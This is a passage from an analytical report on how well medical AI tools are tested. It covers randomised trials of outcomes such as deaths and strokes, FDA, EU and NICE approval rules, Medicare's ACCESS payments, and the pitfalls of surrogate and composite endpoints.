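Reviews of single specialties confirm that researchers seldom measure patient outcomes. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 randomised trials, 22 of which reported a significant benefit on their main measure. AI saved time in all six trials that measured how long a procedure took. In one, with 43,234 patients in Taiwan, software that recognised heart attacks from the ECG cut the time between arrival and reopening the artery by 14 minutes. Only three of the 31 trials had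 what the review calls a hard endpoint (deaths, new vascular events such as strokes, or the return of a disease) as their main measure.

The third of these was a trial of 357 people with persistent atrial fibrillation. The usual treatment is to destroy small areas of heart tissue that set off the irregular rhythm. Doctors gave one group only this treatment, and in the other group they also destroyed areas that the software had picked out. The irregular rhythm returned much less often in the second group (hazard ratio 0.30). The result suggests that treating the extra areas works, but it doesn't show that software chooses them better than a doctor would, since nobody chose extra areas for the control group.

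In a British trial covering 1.55 million patients, some general practices received digital stethoscopes with AI that detects signs of heart disease, along with training in how to use them. Despite the trial's size, new diagnoses of heart failure were no more frequent at these practices than at the others (rate ratio 0.94, interval 0.86 to 1.02). The most likely reason is that most of their patients were never examined with the stethoscope. A smaller trial in Nigeria used a similar stethoscope on 1,195 women who were pregnant or had recently given birth, and it roughly doubled the odds of finding a weak heart. A tool is much more likely to show an effect when it is used on everyone in a trial than when many practices rarely use it.

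Ong and colleagues also combined three trials of software that interprets scans and found 26% fewer major events such as heart attacks and strokes (interval 4% to 42%). One of the trials, a stroke trial from China, contributed about 93% of the patients. Leaving out any one of the three makes the result statistically non-significant.

*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) covers ten trials with about 100,000 patients. Five tested AI and five tested simpler software. Eight reported an improvement in some process measure, such as how early staff recognised that a patient was getting worse, and two reported fewer deaths.

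Primary care has the weakest record. In *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026) found 11 studies up to June 2025. Only four were randomised, and the reviewers judged all four to be at high risk of bias. The tools often improved the way clinics worked, but their effects on patients were small and inconsistent. Only two studies had a predefined way of measuring harm, and none reported how often clinicians overruled the software. The Kenyan trial came out after this search and is stronger than any of the 11 studies.

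### An ECG alert and deaths within 90 days

The Taiwanese alert for patients at high risk of dying has the most direct evidence of any tool in this section, because the researchers randomised individual patients and counted deaths from every cause. The fall in deaths, described earlier, was about seven per 1,000 patients and only just reached statistical significance. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports several other results that help in judging this fall.

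The software warned doctors when a patient's ECG score was higher than those of 95% of the general population. About one hospital patient in ten exceeds that level. Most of the fall in deaths occurred among these patients, whose hazard ratio for death was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.90). They also received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group. An effective alert would produce this pattern, since doctors received no warning about anyone else. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance.

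Heart disease accounts for only part of the apparent reduction in deaths. Among patients with high scores, 0.2% died of heart disease with the alert and 2.4% without it. There were perhaps 800 such patients in each group, which would mean about 2 deaths with the alert and 19 without it. The difference is about 17 deaths, out of the roughly 56 that the alert appears to have prevented. The score also predicts deaths from cancer and sepsis, but a doctor can't learn how to treat either from a warning based on the heart's rhythm. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the alert reduced deaths.

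Part of the difference between the groups could come from care shifting from control patients to flagged patients. The same 39 doctors looked after both groups, and intensive care beds are limited. If alerts drew beds and attention towards flagged patients, equally sick patients in the control group may have received less than usual. The trial would then overstate how much the alerts would help if every sick patient had one.

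The reported effect is also likely to be too large. A trial of this size reaches significance only if it observes a fall of at least 16% in the rate of deaths. If the alert actually cuts deaths by 8%, the trial will usually miss the effect, and any significant reduction it does find will be at least double the true one. Since journals and readers pay more attention to significant results, the first successful trial of a tool tends to overstate its benefit. Several of the researchers could also profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals. A second trial of the same alert, run by people with no stake in it, would be very useful.

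### A warning based on how nurses keep records

A nurse who is worried about a patient checks on them more often and writes more than the rules require, sometimes before the vital signs have changed much. CONCERN is an early warning system that looks for these patterns in nurses' records. It shows every nurse and doctor on the team a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name and updates it every hour.

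Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomised 74 wards and intensive care units at four American hospitals. Only staff on the units assigned to the system saw its icon, and the hospitals did not change their procedures for deteriorating patients.

| | With the icon | Without the icon | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
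|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | – |
| Death as the first event | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis as the first event | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care as the first event | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

A 36% lower death rate would be an extraordinarily large effect for a coloured icon. Patients with the icon also went home sooner, after an average of 157.9 hours compared with 172.7 hours for those without it. The paper reports this difference as 11.2%, but the averages differ by 8.6%.

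The way the researchers counted deaths gives some reason for doubt. They followed each patient only until the first bad event, so someone who was moved to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counts as a transfer, not a death. The icon led to more of these transfers, which by itself lowers the number of deaths in the table. The adjusted figures show about 100 fewer deaths than expected with the icon and about 100 more transfers. The counting method could explain some of the difference in deaths, but it is very unlikely to explain all of it, because all the extra transferred patients would have had to die.

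The researchers also left out patients who had an order not to resuscitate, or to give comfort care only, before any of these events. A red icon may prompt a doctor to discuss such an order with the family. If the family agrees and the patient then dies, the death is not counted in the group with the icon. This could have happened here, since the British study of automated vital signs, described earlier, found that these orders became more common when the alerts were introduced.

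Randomisation also placed 9 intensive care units in the group with the icon and 12 in the group without it, and patients moved between units during their stay. The researchers adjusted for intensive care and assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of the 12-hour shift in which it happened. These corrections are sensible, but they make the result depend on a statistical model. A simpler analysis would place each patient in the group of the first unit that admitted them and count every death within 30 days. If deaths were still lower with the icon, there would be a strong case that CONCERN is the most useful tool in this section.

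### Stroke care in 77 Chinese hospitals

GOLDEN BRIDGE II is the most convincing of these trials, although it found a smaller effect than CONCERN did. It tested decision support for people who had just had an ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks the blood supply to part of the brain. These patients have a high risk of another stroke in the following weeks. Drugs that prevent clots or lower blood pressure or cholesterol reduce that risk, so software can help by getting more patients onto treatments already known to work.

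*Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports a trial of software that combines AI analysis of brain scans with support for treatment decisions. The software was used by 38 hospitals and not by 39 others, and together they enrolled 21,603 patients within seven days of their first symptoms. The main outcome was a new stroke, a heart attack or a death from vascular disease within three months. Ong and colleagues give a hazard ratio of 0.74, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.93. In their pooled analysis, where nearly all the patients come from this trial, 3.2% of patients had an event with AI and 4.3% without it, or roughly ten fewer events per 1,000 patients with AI.

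The design avoids several of CONCERN's problems. The researchers randomised whole hospitals, so few patients would have moved between groups, and doctors with the software had little chance to influence doctors without it. The American Heart Association's summary of the results, *GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2024), reports that the quality of care also improved, so the software could plausibly have improved the outcome through better care.

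The trial doesn't show which part of the package helped. Doctors knew whether they had the software, and those who did got scan analysis and treatment advice together. A printed checklist might have achieved some of the same benefit, but no group of hospitals tested one. This may not matter to a hospital in China that wants fewer second strokes, but it should matter to a developer who wants to know whether the AI was necessary. Better-equipped hospitals may also gain less. BMJ Group quotes the researchers as recommending the system particularly for regions with few resources and many strokes.

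Some coverage claimed more than the main result showed. NeuroNews headlined its 2025 report *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality*, but the trial's main outcome combined vascular deaths with strokes and heart attacks, and a combined outcome can improve without any change in deaths.

### Chatbots and automated coaching

Ceccarelli and colleagues found the highest success rate among tools that talk to patients or coach them, with positive results in 19 of 22 trials. These trials are also among the weakest, because many were small and brief and relied on patients' own reports. In one trial of 70 people, the group given a chatbot called Woebot reported less depression after two weeks. Participants in such a trial know whether they got the chatbot, and may report feeling better because they expect to.

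Two Spanish trials of chatbots for people who want to quit smoking are more informative, because quitting has well-established benefits. In the first, with 240 smokers, 27.5% of the chatbot group and 15.0% of the control group were not smoking after a year. Among those who stayed with the programme, the figures were 64.7% and 40.0%, but these people were probably more determined from the start. In the second trial, with 513 smokers in ordinary primary care, breath tests confirmed that 26.0% of the chatbot group and 18.8% of the control group had stopped after six months, a smaller but still useful benefit.

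The choice of comparison matters a great deal when judging these tools. In 12 of the 54 trials in the review, the control group got nothing or joined a waiting list, and almost any regular contact might do better than that. Comparison with human coaches or therapists is a harder test. In those trials the software mostly did about as well as the humans, which is a good result for a service with too few therapists.

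Most of these systems are older and simpler than today's language models. Of the 31 heart trials that Ong and colleagues found, only one tested an LLM, and its main measure was which clinical assessments specialists preferred. The Chinese trial described earlier, of a chatbot used before appointments, found a fall in prescriptions, but that doesn't show whether the patients recovered any better.

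### What the successful trials have in common

The trials that counted serious events suggest some ways to tell in advance which tools are worth an outcome trial, but there are too few of them to be sure. Looking only at the successes also risks mistaking a coincidence for a cause.

| Trial | Patients or stays | Serious events counted | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG alert, Taiwan | 15,965 | About 630 deaths | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |
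| CONCERN, United States | 60,893 | 446 deaths | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| GOLDEN BRIDGE II, China | 21,603 | Several hundred vascular events | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93) |
| MASAI, Sweden | 105,934 | About 175 interval cancers | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

The three trials with a significant result each had more than 400 events (third column), while MASAI had the most participants and the fewest events. A trial's power depends much more on the number of events than on the number of people. Hospital patients and people who have just had a stroke have many events in a short time, so researchers can get an answer in three months that would take years among healthy women.

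Focusing on one disease seems to help but isn't essential. GOLDEN BRIDGE II and MASAI each addressed one disease, while the ECG alert and CONCERN warned of deterioration from any cause.

Ceccarelli and colleagues argue that decision support works better when it is part of the normal course of care than when it interrupts doctors with another message, though they point out that no trial has compared the two approaches directly. Their examples are persuasive. In Denmark, software that listened to emergency calls recognised 85% of cardiac arrests, but the people taking the calls often ignored its alerts and did not recognise significantly more arrests than usual. In an American trial, software suggested diagnoses missing from patients' records, and doctors accepted only 22% of its suggestions. By contrast, in a study of 6,848 patients, a pneumonia tool built into the routine of emergency departments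 was followed by 38% lower odds of death within 30 days. However, deaths also fell with the Taiwanese alert, which was the kind of message that doctors are said to ignore.

A warning can help patients only if staff have an effective way to respond. Staff in the Taiwanese and American hospitals could examine a flagged patient within minutes and move them to intensive care, and doctors in the Chinese hospitals could prescribe proven drugs. The Swiss nurses who tried to keep high-risk patients from returning to hospital had no treatment as effective as these.

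Existing records make such trials affordable. Rossetti and colleagues took all their data from the hospitals' own record systems, so they could follow 60,893 stays without telephoning anyone. A screening trial in Sweden can use the country's existing system for inviting women and registering their cancers. The Kenyan trial had to find each patient again, so every extra participant added to the cost.

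Frequent events, strong treatments and complete records are common in large hospitals and much rarer in primary care, where most people with minor illnesses get better anyway. The shortage of proven benefits in primary care may therefore partly reflect how hard they are to measure there. The successes so far come from places where AI had the best chance of showing a benefit, so they give little reason to expect a similar effect in a clinic that treats coughs and fevers.

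## What regulators and payers require

Trials that measure deaths or strokes are rare partly because a company can usually sell a medical AI tool without one. Regulators in the United States and the European Union mainly ask whether the software is safe and performs as the company claims, and accuracy tests are often enough to show that. Insurers and health services could ask for more evidence before they pay, and a few have begun to do so.

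### Clearance by similarity

Most AI devices on the American market got there through the FDA's 510(k) route. The company has to persuade the FDA that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. For example, a company with new software for detecting collapsed lungs might show that the software reads stored X-rays about as accurately as an older product.

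*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the FDA authorised up to 2023. Of these, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo (for new kinds of device with nothing comparable on sale) and 3 through premarket approval (the strictest route). Only six of the 691 had reported data from a randomised trial. Hayes (2025) reports in *Study* that, of a larger set of 903 devices, 505 had a clinical performance study available when the FDA cleared them, but such a study doesn't have to follow patients.

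In a more recent count, Abulibdeh and colleagues linked 34 of 1,357 devices to a registered trial and 3 to a trial of patient outcomes. The evidence was uneven, with trials for 12 of 126 heart devices but only 3 of 1,059 radiology devices. The FDA's list has kept growing, to more than 1,600 devices by December 2026, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026).

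Comparing a new product with an old one is a sound way to judge it if someone has shown that the old one helps patients and that the new one finds the same patients. But 510(k) doesn't require evidence that the old product helps patients. The old product may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older one, so a series of products can be cleared without evidence that any of them helps patients.

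### Decision support that needs no clearance

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that in 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software from FDA review if it meets four conditions. The software must work with medical information, must not analyse images or signals such as ECGs, and must make its recommendations to health professionals. Those professionals must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). The Taipei heart alert would not qualify because it analyses ECGs. A tool that comments on a clinician's notes, as AI Consult does in Kenya, might qualify if sold in the United States.

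The FDA widened the exemption in practice on 6 January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the agency will no longer enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter point out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) adds that the FDA skipped the usual public comment. A day later the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports.

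The exemption is based on the assumption that doctors will catch bad advice if they can see the reasons for it. The skin disease study by Chanda and colleagues casts some doubt on this, because passages that looked convincing often led doctors to accept a wrong answer.

Regulators have so far set few rules for software built on language models. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device that uses generative AI, though in March 2026 the agency gave one patient-facing application a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

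### Europe's device rules

In the European Union, a company needs a CE mark to sell medical software. For software that informs diagnosis or treatment, the Medical Device Regulation usually requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to check the company's evidence. This evidence must include a clinical evaluation, a review of what is known about the device's safety, performance and benefit.

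The regulation requires new clinical studies mainly for implants and devices in the highest risk class. For software outside these groups, a company may be able to rely on published research, data from an equivalent device or tests on stored cases. The regulation's definition of clinical benefit includes outcomes related to diagnosis, so a company can count a more accurate diagnosis as a benefit without showing that more patients recover.

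The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including checks on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses the Act lists, such as triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Both dates reflect a postponement under an amendment in force since July 2026. The duties mostly concern how companies build and supervise the software, so companies won't need an outcome trial to meet them.

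### England's evidence tiers

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and tools are worth paying for. A tool can therefore be legal to sell and still fail to win NICE's support. NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* sorts products into tiers by what they do:

| Tier | Purpose | Example |
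|---|---|---|
| A | Saves money or staff time, with no direct effect on patients' health | Software that schedules appointments |
| B | Helps people look after their own health | A symptom diary |
| C | Diagnoses, treats or guides care | Software that reads chest X-rays |

Tier C has the strictest standards. The framework guides companies and the people who decide on funding, but companies are not legally required to meet it.

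NICE has two routes for AI and digital tools, one for early use while the evidence is still incomplete and one for routine use (Unwin, Njoroge and colleagues, *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*). In January 2026 it conditionally endorsed eight digital tools for asthma and gave their makers three years to produce enough evidence for a full endorsement (McCarty, 2026, *NICE offers conditional endorsement for eight apps for asthma*). Yesil reports draft guidance that would similarly limit five AI tools for prostate scans to a two-year trial period.

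This gets a promising tool to patients early and gives its maker a deadline. But if every clinic can use the tool during those years, there may be no control group, and the new evidence could be another before-and-after comparison. NICE could avoid this by choosing at random which clinics start first.

The reward for good evidence is also growing. HTN's *NICE launches national health tech access programme to support tech roll out* (2026) describes a programme under which the NHS will start to pay for cost-effective devices and digital tools consistently across the country.

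### Who pays for a trial and who gains

The company that makes a tool usually pays to test it. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, and 28 of the 34 used accuracy or another surrogate as their main measure. Outcome trials can be very expensive. In the breast cancer trial that Nercessian and colleagues simulated, 4,079 MRI scans at $1,500 each would cost about $6.1 million, not counting staff or follow-up.

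If a company pays for a trial of its product and the result is good, much of the gain goes to others. Patients have fewer strokes or cancers, insurers pay for less treatment, and a rival can have its own product cleared as equivalent to the tested one without paying for a trial. If the result is bad, the company loses sales, while rivals that never ran a trial can keep selling.

Abulibdeh and colleagues add that start-ups usually work on short funding cycles, that their investors value FDA clearance far more than evidence of benefit, and that insurers often pay for cleared devices whether or not such evidence exists. Skipping the trial is therefore a sensible choice for a company. Requiring a trial from every maker of a given kind of tool would remove the disadvantage of being the only one to run it. Public or charitable money can also fund trials. The Kenyan trial did not depend on a company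 with something to sell because the Gates Foundation funded it.

### What a trial report should contain

When someone does run a trial, three voluntary standards set out what to write down:

| Standard | Applies to | Examples of what it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | The plan for a randomised trial | The software's version, the skills its users need, and how the trial will handle poor or missing input data |
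| CONSORT-AI (2020) | The report of a finished randomised trial | How the software's output fed into decisions, an analysis of its errors, and whether others can get access to it |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use on patients, before a large trial | How often users disagreed with the software and why, and what changed during the study |

These details affect how far a reader can trust or reuse a result. For example, the Kenyan report names the release of GPT-4o that AI Consult used, so readers know that the model may have changed during the trial. The primary care studies reviewed by Naye and colleagues left out how often clinicians overruled the software, so a reader can't tell whether a tool failed because its advice was poor or because clinicians didn't follow it.

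Harvard AIM's *AI in randomized clinical trials* summarises an older review of 41 trials, none of which met every item in CONSORT-AI. This is a strict measure, because a report that omits one item counts the same as a report that omits ten. Even full compliance would not make a trial useful to patients, since a report can meet every item and still describe a trial that measured only accuracy. HTN's *NICE launches reporting standards and tool for evaluations of AI technologies* reports that NICE has issued a separate standard for studies of value for money, after a review found unclear information about the AI and conflicts of interest.

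### Trials before sale, or checks afterwards

People who want trials before sale often point to recalls. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis in which 6% of 950 AI devices were associated with recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) quotes the study's lead author as saying that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. The vast majority of all AI devices have not been through trials either, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. To show that trials prevent recalls, researchers would have to compare recall rates for devices that had been through trials and devices that had not.

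A better argument is that an untested tool may use up money and attention without helping anyone. The Welsh risk software raised the cost of care by £76 per patient without reducing emergency admissions. Trials also become harder to run after a tool has spread, because staff come to rely on it and fewer hospitals can serve as controls.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly judged rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chinese stroke software prevented roughly ten strokes, heart attacks or vascular deaths per 1,000 patients. In a country with 100,000 such patients a year, delaying an equally good tool by two years would mean about 2,000 more of these events. But this calculation requires knowing that the tool works, which a trial showed for the stroke software.

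Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a compromise. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* summarises it as studies of at least 500 patients before clearance and trials of 2,000 or more afterwards. A fixed number of patients is a poor rule, because what a trial can detect depends on how common the outcome is. With 1,000 patients in each group and no allowance for clustering, a trial could reliably detect a fall in the outcome's rate from 20% to about 15%. If the outcome affected 2% of patients, as treatment failure did in Kenya, the tool would have to prevent about 70% of cases for the same trial to detect the effect reliably.

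The requirement should vary with the risk. In its discussion paper, the FDA considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach. A trial before sale is easiest to justify for software that acts without a professional checking it and could seriously hurt someone. Hospitals could start using a lower-risk tool at once and randomise its launch.

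The FDA has asked for comments on how to measure the performance of devices already in use. MedTech Dive reports that hospitals replied that manufacturers should do the monitoring because many hospitals lack the resources. Industry groups wanted the agency to rely on the quality checks that manufacturers already run, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

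In November 2026 the head of ECRI, a non-profit that studies medical device safety, said it had an FDA contract to develop a way of evaluating AI devices in hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he gave no timetable. According to Yesil, ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027 and analyse 12 months of data, so results are unlikely before 2028. The project could reveal devices whose accuracy drops in practice, but unless some of the hospitals randomise, it will provide much less evidence about whether patients are better off.

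### Medicare's payments for results

Medicare, the US public insurance for older and some disabled people, has a programme called ACCESS that pays organisations to manage chronic conditions with technology, including AI, and ties part of the payment to patients' health. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, had accepted more than 150 organisations by April 2026 (CMS, 2026). They include AI start-ups such as Doctronic, according to Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model*.

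CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* sets targets for each patient for the end of a 12-month period, such as lowering systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) by 10 points or bringing it below 130. Other targets cover cholesterol, weight, blood sugar, pain, and symptoms of depression or anxiety. Pain and mood are patient outcomes, and the other measures are surrogates.

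CMS holds back half of the payment until the year is over. An organisation gets the full amount if at least 50% of its patients meet all their targets. If 40% do, it gets 40 ÷ 50, or 80%, of the full amount. The outcome rule never cuts the payment by more than half. For diabetes, kidney disease and heart disease, the full amount is $420 per patient in the first year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *CMS ACCESS Model Update*.

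Some patients would meet their targets with ordinary care, partly through regression to the mean, since people often join when their readings are unusually high. If 30% would do so, an organisation that added nothing would still earn 60% of the full payment. An organisation that raised the share to 80% would earn no more than one that raised it to 50%. Organisations might also treat patients too aggressively to meet the targets, which CMS says it will watch for.

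ACCESS also has a randomised control group, which is unusual for a payment scheme. In the first year, about one in ten eligible applicants are randomly assigned to go without the programme for 12 months, while keeping their usual Medicare benefits. CMS plans to compare the groups using insurance claims and surveys, so it can check whether the programme both keeps people out of hospital and improves their readings. A 90:10 split needs about 2.8 times as many patients as an even split to detect the same effect, but a national programme may well enrol enough. The comparison measures the effect of being offered the whole programme, which includes many different technologies, so a good result would not show which of them work.

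The programme started on 5 July 2026, so no patient will complete a full year before July 2027. CMS is already expanding it. Letters about it were reaching Medicare patients in November, according to *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (NCPA, 2026). *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that CMS will add heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco in spring 2027. CMS may shrink or drop the control group in later years, depending on how many people enrol and whether the evaluation can detect an effect.

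## Stand-ins for outcomes: expert ratings, care processes and early signs

Medicare's ACCESS programme can check a patient's blood pressure within a year, but the strokes prevented by lowering it may be decades away. Most tests of medical AI also measure a stand-in for the outcome. Researchers count correct prescriptions or tumours found early, or ask experts to rate a doctor's notes, and hope that better results on these measures mean better health for patients. Some of these stand-ins are good enough to base a decision on, but others have led to wrong conclusions.

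### Close to the tool or close to the patient

Suppose software reminds doctors to prescribe a drug that prevents strokes. In this invented example, 4.2% of patients who take the drug have a stroke within five years, compared with 6.2% of those who don't. The reminders raise the share of patients taking it from 60% to 75%.

| Measure | Without reminders | With reminders | Patients needed per group |
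|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the drug | 60% | 75% | 150 |
| Stroke within five years | 5.0% | 4.7% | 80,000 |

The last column uses the sample-size formula from the Kenyan trial but leaves out clustering. The reminders act directly on prescriptions, so a small trial can detect the change and attribute it to them. Detecting a change in strokes takes a larger trial, because strokes also depend on age, smoking, diet and luck, and the reminders prevent only three per 1,000 patients. Prescriptions are a useful measure here only because the drug is known to prevent strokes.

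### Why correlation is not enough

In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, drugs that suppress extra heartbeats reduced abnormal heartbeats but increased the risk of sudden death. The treatment had seemed sensible because people with many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists this among several similar failures, including fluoride treatment that made bones denser while fractures became more common. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* gives another example, the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which lowered blood sugar but did not reduce cardiovascular risk and was linked to more hospital admissions for heart failure.

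*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, yet the treatment harms patients overall.

In an invented example, software advises intensive care doctors on drug doses for patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure has fallen dangerously because of an infection. The researchers use whether blood pressure recovers within three days as a surrogate for survival.

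| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure recovered | 50 of 500 died (10%) | 120 of 600 died (20%) |
| Blood pressure did not recover | 250 of 500 died (50%) | 220 of 400 died (55%) |
| All patients | 300 of 1,000 died (30%) | 340 of 1,000 died (34%) |

Blood pressure recovered in 60% of patients with the software and 50% without it. In both groups, patients whose blood pressure recovered were much more likely to survive. Based only on the death rates in the left-hand column, we would expect 260 deaths with the software (600 × 10% + 400 × 50%), 40 fewer than without it. Instead, there were 40 more deaths with the software than without it, perhaps because the higher doses that raised blood pressure also strained the heart. According to *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies*, a real sepsis drug similarly reversed shock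 more often within 72 hours but raised the death rate.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that rules out such cases in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). The surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient had should tell them nothing more about the patient's risk:

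risk of outcome, given surrogate and treatment = risk of outcome, given surrogate alone

Prentice's condition is that patients with the same surrogate history have the same rate of events at each moment of follow-up, whichever treatment they receive. The surrogate must also predict the outcome. In the dosing software example, blood pressure recovery fails the first condition because patients whose blood pressure recovered had a 20% risk of dying with the software and a 10% risk without it.

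The criterion is hard to use because checking it requires data on the outcomes that the surrogate was supposed to replace, and a small trial could easily miss a difference in risk. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) call the criterion conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice.

Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, give three reasons surrogates mislead. The surrogate may accompany the disease without causing the outcome, it may reflect only one of several ways the disease does harm, or the treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease. The last problem applies to software as well as drugs, because software's warnings lead to biopsies, operations and prescriptions, which have side effects.

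### Comparing effects across many trials

A more practical test uses completed trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. Researchers calculate the treatment's effect on both in each trial, then check whether trials with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. Weir and Taylor rank this trial-level evidence above a correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients, which they rank above biological plausibility alone.

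By this test, blood pressure is a good stand-in for outcomes. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger falls in blood pressure went with larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths. They warn that this may not hold for other ways of lowering blood pressure, such as a procedure on the nerves of the kidney. By the same reasoning, lower readings are stronger evidence of benefit when an AI coach gets people to take proven drugs regularly than when it only teaches them to sit quietly before taking a reading.

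In cancer screening, the obvious surrogate for deaths is the number of cancers found at a late stage. Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues (2025), in *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials*, compared screening's effects on late-stage cancers and on cancer deaths in 57 trials. The correlation, where 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for lung cancer, 0.79 for breast cancer and 0.58 for bowel cancer. Weir and Taylor report that Germany's health technology agency treats a surrogate as highly reliable only if the lower end of the correlation's 95% interval is at least 0.85. The lower end was 0.84 for lung cancer, just below that threshold, and far lower for breast cancer (0.49) and bowel cancer (0.27).

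Most of the breast cancer trials compared screening with usual care, rather than comparing different ways of reading mammograms. Even a strong correlation would therefore be indirect evidence about AI, whose benefit depends on the extra cancers it finds in women who are already screened.

Such correlations can also be too high if the analysis ignores the uncertainty in each trial's results. Long, Roy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* that if a control group has more late-stage cancers by chance, it will usually have more cancer deaths too, which makes screening look good on both measures. They simulated sets of ten trials of a screening test that had no effect, with 20,000 people in each group. In 94% of the sets, a simple analysis found a significant link between the estimated effects on late-stage cancers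 and on deaths.

In another of their scenarios, screening reduces the number of late-stage cancers, but nobody benefits. Without screening, 200 out of 10,000 people have a cancer found late, and 150 of them die. Another 100 have a cancer found early, and 10 of them die, which makes 160 deaths in total. Screening finds 25 of the deadly late cancers early, but they are no more treatable than before. Late-stage cancers fall by 12.5%, from 200 to 175, and 160 people still die.

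Even a valid surrogate may make the benefit look larger than it is. Weir and Taylor describe a comparison of 185 trials in leading medical journals. Treatment effects were on average 28% to 48% larger in the trials that used a surrogate. The trials tested different treatments, so the comparison is rough.

### Composite outcomes

A composite outcome counts every patient who has at least one of several events, such as a stroke or a death. This gives researchers more events, so they need fewer patients. Treatment failure in the Kenyan trial and the main outcome of the Chinese stroke trial were both composites.

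The danger is that the commonest event, which is often the mildest, decides the result. In this invented trial, each group has 10,000 patients and nobody has more than one event:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Return visit with unresolved symptoms | 400 | 320 |
| Hospital admission | 80 | 80 |
| Death | 20 | 26 |
| Any of these | 500 | 426 |

The composite falls by a statistically significant 15%, while deaths rise by 30%. The rise in deaths could easily be due to chance, but the trial doesn't show that the tool saves lives. Manyara and colleagues ask researchers to report the effect on every component when a composite includes a surrogate, and doing so is sensible for any composite.

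Composite outcomes are also hard to interpret when the tool triggers one of the events they count. An unplanned move to intensive care normally counts as a bad event, but the CONCERN warning icon led to more of these moves, possibly because staff noticed sooner that patients were getting worse. If so, a composite that combined these moves with deaths would count prompt responses as failures.

### The same care plans, judged in four ways

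Both Kenyan studies relied partly on experts who rated clinicians' notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested how much the verdict depends on who is judging. They studied 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. Each visit went as follows:

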